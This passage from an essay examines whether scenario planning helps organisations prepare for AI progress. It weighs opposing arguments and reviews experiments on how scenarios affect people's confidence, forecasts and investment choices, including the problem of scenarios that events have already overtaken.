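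Persson and colleagues wanted participants to feel that the scenarios were theirs. They criticise the usual practice, in which participants supply ideas, experts write the scenarios separately, and the writing remains a "black box". Their workshop replaced the experts with ChatGPT, but the managers still took no part in the writing. They did at least plan to survey the managers on whether they felt ownership of the scenarios and how well they remembered them.

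For AI, the more serious loss is the ability to revise the scenario. If a treaty fails or a new system arrives early, the people who built the chain of events can tell which later events no longer make sense. Managers who have only read a polished story or watched a video would have to ask for a new one, and would have little basis for judging whether it was better.

Unum's process avoids most of this because people built the chains of events before the software turned them into stories. A company planning for AI could keep those chains and bring back a few participants whenever a signpost showed something unexpected. They might revise the chains in an afternoon, and a language model could redraft the stories that evening.

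## The defence that scenarios are not forecasts, and the experiments that test it

Even a company that could revise its scenarios in an afternoon would sometimes plan with outdated ones. Many practitioners don't count this as a failure, because they never meant the scenarios as forecasts. Whether that defence holds depends on how scenarios affect the people who use them, which researchers have studied in experiments since at least 1993.

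### Opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty

Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, argues in *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (IMD, 2023) that companies should stop using scenario planning to prepare for AI. He reasons that nobody can forecast AI progress because it is exponential and speeds itself up. He adds that it depends on many technologies that affect one another. He lists 24, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and used ChatGPT to calculate that they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. In his view, scenario planning works best with a single critical uncertainty, such as the oil price, and nobody could write coherent, plausible and likely scenarios about so many interacting technologies.

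The count of combinations is the weakest step in the argument. A list of 24 items has 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible subsets, so the figure is slightly wrong, and most of those subsets would not change any decision a company faces. Some of the entries also overlap, such as "deep learning and neural networks" and "advanced machine learning algorithms". Every workshop starts with too many forces, which is why groups cluster and rank them. Oulu's 146 forces have a 44-digit number of possible subsets, yet the group ended up with twelve usable scenarios.

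Michel makes a stronger point when he warns that interacting technologies can lead to outcomes nobody would foresee by extending current trends, but that is a problem for any plan about AI. His alternative is for companies to keep learning, under the headings educate, embrace, execute, evolve, explore and evaluate. This would help a firm choose which software to try next, but it would help much less with a hospital building or a ten-year training programme, which somebody has to commit to before the learning is finished.

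Corin Katzke started from much the same uncertainty in a 2024 piece for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that strategists should test their plans against several possible futures because neither experts nor forecasters can reliably predict AI. Experts disagree widely. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which they cannot do for a transition to very powerful AI because there has never been one. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, predictions on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, specialists and forecasters with excellent records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without converging.

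One of Katzke's examples also answers Michel's point about the number of possible combinations. Kilian and colleagues described the future of AI with 14 parameters, which allow 15,116,544 combinations, nearly as many as Michel counted, and used morphological analysis to reduce them to four scenarios. However, they based the reduction on a survey of expert forecasts, and Katzke concedes that the four scenarios can predict the future only as well as those experts can.

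Katzke's argument is weakest when he moves from "forecasts are unreliable" to "use scenarios", because evidence against forecasting is not evidence for scenario planning. He also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that strategists must then decide which scenarios are more likely. Those judgements are forecasts of the kind he distrusts, which is perhaps why he calls scenario planning a complement to forecasting and not a replacement.

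A few strategies avoid the problem. Katzke cites Anthropic's plan to develop safety techniques and ways of measuring how safe a system is. If safety is easy, the techniques will help developers build safe systems, and the measurements will confirm that the techniques work. If safety is impossible, the measurements could convince other people of the danger. Anthropic can justify both kinds of work without knowing how hard safety is, although it would need some idea of the odds to divide its staff between them.

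### What the defence claims and what it gives up

Unlike Michel, who wants scenarios to be likely, most practitioners want them to be useful. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, for example, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend scenario planning as a way to improve decisions and learning "without trying to predict the future".

Defenders of scenario planning argue that people plan badly because they hold too firmly to one assumed future. A believable story about a different future weakens that assumption and leads them to prepare for more than one outcome. The story can do this whether or not it comes true, so defenders say that events overtaking it do not show that the exercise failed.

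The defence that scenarios are not forecasts answers the simplest complaint about the UK's 2023 scenarios, that AI had advanced beyond one of them within three years. But the same reasoning rules out counting correct predictions as evidence for the method, so practitioners have to stop citing Shell and the oil shock as proof that it works. The method's value then depends entirely on whether it improves judgement, which researchers can measure. Evidence that scenarios change people's judgement is not enough, because a vivid story could just as easily lead to a worse decision.

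Chermack and colleagues call the method's advantages "proven", but acknowledge that there are no standard objective criteria for the quality of a scenario. Several of them teach, practise or study scenario planning for a living, so the experiments are better evidence than their endorsement.

Success stories are also weak evidence that scenario planning works. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario about a deregulated global market persuaded the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations, but UPS might have invested anyway. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls accounts like this "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they don't show the method's limits or how it works.

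### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Practitioners often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. The evidence on this is contradictory.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, asked MBA students to forecast quantities linked to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin or market share, and to put a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which was the hoped-for effect. But the experiment had no control group, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. The students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them to think again.

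*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) used a control group and found the reverse. Its 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then made forecasts for the next fifty years on topics including Chicago's murder rate. Those who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower confidence compared with reading one. This may conflict less with the earlier result than it seems to, because Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished how confident people felt from how uncertain their forecasts were. Someone can feel surer after reading a scenario and still forecast a wide range.

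Neither experiment could show whether the forecasts became more accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, could check this because they generated the demand data themselves. They gave 68 business students charts of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the following week. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students who saw only the charts missed it by 17 units on average, while those who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario missed it by 23 or 24. Forecasting software missed it by 11.

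The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. In all the groups, nearly every estimate understated how much demand varied. Goodwin and colleagues think that students focused on whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and dismissed the other, so they mistook noise for a trend. A manager who reads hopeful and gloomy AI scenarios in the week of an impressive product launch could easily do the same. The comparison is loose, though, because these scenarios were short notes about next week's sales, and because AI has a real trend, so its latest results deserve more weight than a random jump in phone orders.

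Seeing an opposite scenario can also distort how people judge the one they are using. In the experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people based a forecast on one scenario. Those who had also seen an opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although the second scenario should have made no difference. This is a problem for the two-by-two matrix, whose diagonal corners are opposites by design.

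### Do they change what people choose?

The experimental results are more favourable for decisions than for confidence. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as a loss instead of a gain. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, though, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just finished an absorbing exercise may think well of the result, so the finding on framing is more convincing.

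*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts on the same problem, which is the comparison that matters most for this defence. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a software tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. However, the safest strategy across all futures may be mediocre in the one that occurs.

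Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced people on real decisions. They ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies for shipping executives, owners of haulage firms, government planners and others who knew the region. At the first two, the experts judged investments such as highways and rail lines over a 30-year horizon. They answered a questionnaire before seeing any scenario. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. The experts discussed their scenario, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon they heard from the other groups and answered the questionnaire a third time.

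Average confidence barely changed. At a seaport, where the experts assessed 15 investments, it was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent afterwards. But many individual judgements changed, including 69 per cent of those at the port and 55 per cent at a state transport department. There was no control group here either, and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice within a week, so some of these changes are probably noise.

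The direction of the changes is more informative. Of all the judgements that the port experts changed after working with one scenario, 47 per cent became more favourable and 53 per cent less favourable. For investments that suited the scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were towards a more favourable view, and for those the group considered wasteful, 69 per cent were towards a less favourable one. The evidence is somewhat weaker than Phadnis and colleagues suggest. They report that chance alone would produce such differences less than once in 1,000 tries, but an ordinary binomial test on their figures puts it nearer once in 100. The group's vote also determined which investments counted as suiting the scenario, so some experts may have been following their colleagues more than the scenario.

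At each agency, experts changed only 36 per cent of the judgements they had been completely sure of. They changed about three-quarters of their other judgements. Part of the gap comes from the scale, since someone at the top can only move down. But the gap still suggests that scenarios have the least effect on the people practitioners most want to reach, such as a minister who is certain that AI is hype or that superintelligence will arrive in 2028.

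The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts at a federal agency each chose one of four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, for a total of 351 choices.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
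| Option 4, set aside money for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is probably the most useful result for AI planning, because a flexible commitment does less damage when the evidence changes within months. The study has the usual weakness of a before-and-after design, and experts could see in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, so some may have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. Half of the choices were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues do not know how long the effect lasts. If it fades within weeks, officials who hold a workshop every three years would plan much as before for most of that time.

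### Would the results carry over to AI?

None of these experiments was about AI, where scenarios could change opinions more or less than they did in the experiments on roads and fish. Transport experts agree on what a highway does, but participants in an AI workshop may disagree about what present systems can do, let alone future ones. Those with firm opinions might change their minds less than the transport experts did, while those with none might accept the first story they are given.

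One finding concerns the workshop method itself and should carry over more easily. In a controlled experiment, Derbyshire simulated an intuitive logics exercise and asked participants to assign extreme values to groups of driving forces. The instructions called for values that were either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". Participants asked for plausible values gave no more extreme answers than participants asked for probable ones. The range widened only when participants were asked for surprising values.

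The standard method asks for plausible extremes, so a group may produce a range hardly wider than a forecast's. This weakens the claim that scenarios and forecasts are different in kind. It may also help explain why AI passed the lowest of the UK's 2023 scenarios so soon, although the office's experts had a much harder estimation task than participants in an experiment. A facilitator can easily correct for this by asking for surprising outcomes at each end of the capability axis.

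Working through several explanations also has mixed effects. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* reports experiments in which it made people more willing to delay action and look for information, but could also leave them feeling that they needed no more data. The second effect could harm a ministry's planning around AI, because a group that feels it has covered every possibility has less reason to check the next set of test results.

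### When part of the scenario is already false

The defence is hardest to maintain when events have already overtaken a scenario. Phadnis and colleagues found that experts moved towards investments that suited whichever scenario they had studied. That finding does not depend on the scenario being possible, so an official who studied AI Disappoints in late 2026 would probably move towards plans that suit weak AI, even though AI was already more capable than the scenario assumed. Defenders say scenarios are meant to change judgement, but this change would make the official's judgement worse.

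An outdated scenario can also spoil the comparison between plans. In the transport workshops, an investment counted as robust if it was useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. Suppose a department applied this rule to a proposal to hire a team to test autonomous AI agents. The team would look largely wasteful in AI Disappoints, where few organisations use such agents, so the proposal would fail because of a future that can no longer happen.

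How well the defence works depends largely on which part of the scenario is false. It works well for mistakes about who does something or when. For example, the UK's Wild West scenario had states releasing advanced open models, rather than companies like DeepSeek, but this hardly matters because its readers would have been thinking about the right risk either way.

The defence works badly when the mistake concerns the range. A set of scenarios implies that the future will probably fall between its extremes, which is a modest forecast even if it isn't called one. When AI passes the lower extreme, the middle of the range also becomes too low, and a cautious reader is likely to settle on the middle. Goodwin and colleagues left a middle scenario out of their experiment because it might have drawn attention away from the extremes.

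An outdated scenario can still be useful if readers know that it is outdated. Officials who learned how soon AI progress overtook the "AI Disappoints" scenario might trust their own expectations for 2030 a little less. If the scenario were presented as current, it would encourage them to expect too little of AI.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officials to read one of four documents: the 2023 scenarios, the same scenarios with the outdated parts marked, the 2026 scenarios, or a short factual briefing on current AI. Each official would then estimate a range for AI capability in 2030 and choose between a fixed programme and a flexible one. If the unmarked 2023 scenarios produced lower ranges than the briefing did, those scenarios would be anchoring officials instead of broadening their thinking.

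### From the workshop to the decision

The Government Office for Science describes its AI scenarios as widely used. That is encouraging, but a department can hold a lively workshop without changing its plans.

Chermack and colleagues summarise two cases that show how wide the gap can be between producing scenarios and acting on them. Wade and colleagues examined public reports from 24 large Australian companies about their climate scenarios. Most reports gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some described concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a team produced scenarios in which commercial and foreign spaceflight became important. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios in 2006, when many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The centre later adopted one of the scenarios'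 ideas, which was to link NASA with commercial and international partners.

González and Heracleous, who studied the NASA case, give the scenarios some of the credit for that change. One of them had worked at the agency for more than thirty years, which gave the study unusual access but made it less independent. The growth of commercial spaceflight might have persuaded the leaders even without the scenarios. Even if the scenarios helped, AI planners cannot count on such a slow effect, because an idea rejected in 2026 and revived several years later would come too late for a plan that ends in 2030.

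*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and concludes that interviewing participants before the workshop can help organisers judge how receptive an organisation is.

The UK office could test whether its scenarios influence decisions by asking each department to record its preferred option, and how sure it is, before it reads the scenarios. The department would answer again after the workshop and six months later. If the office offered the workshops to some departments a few months before others, in random order, the departments still waiting would be the control group that the transport studies lacked.
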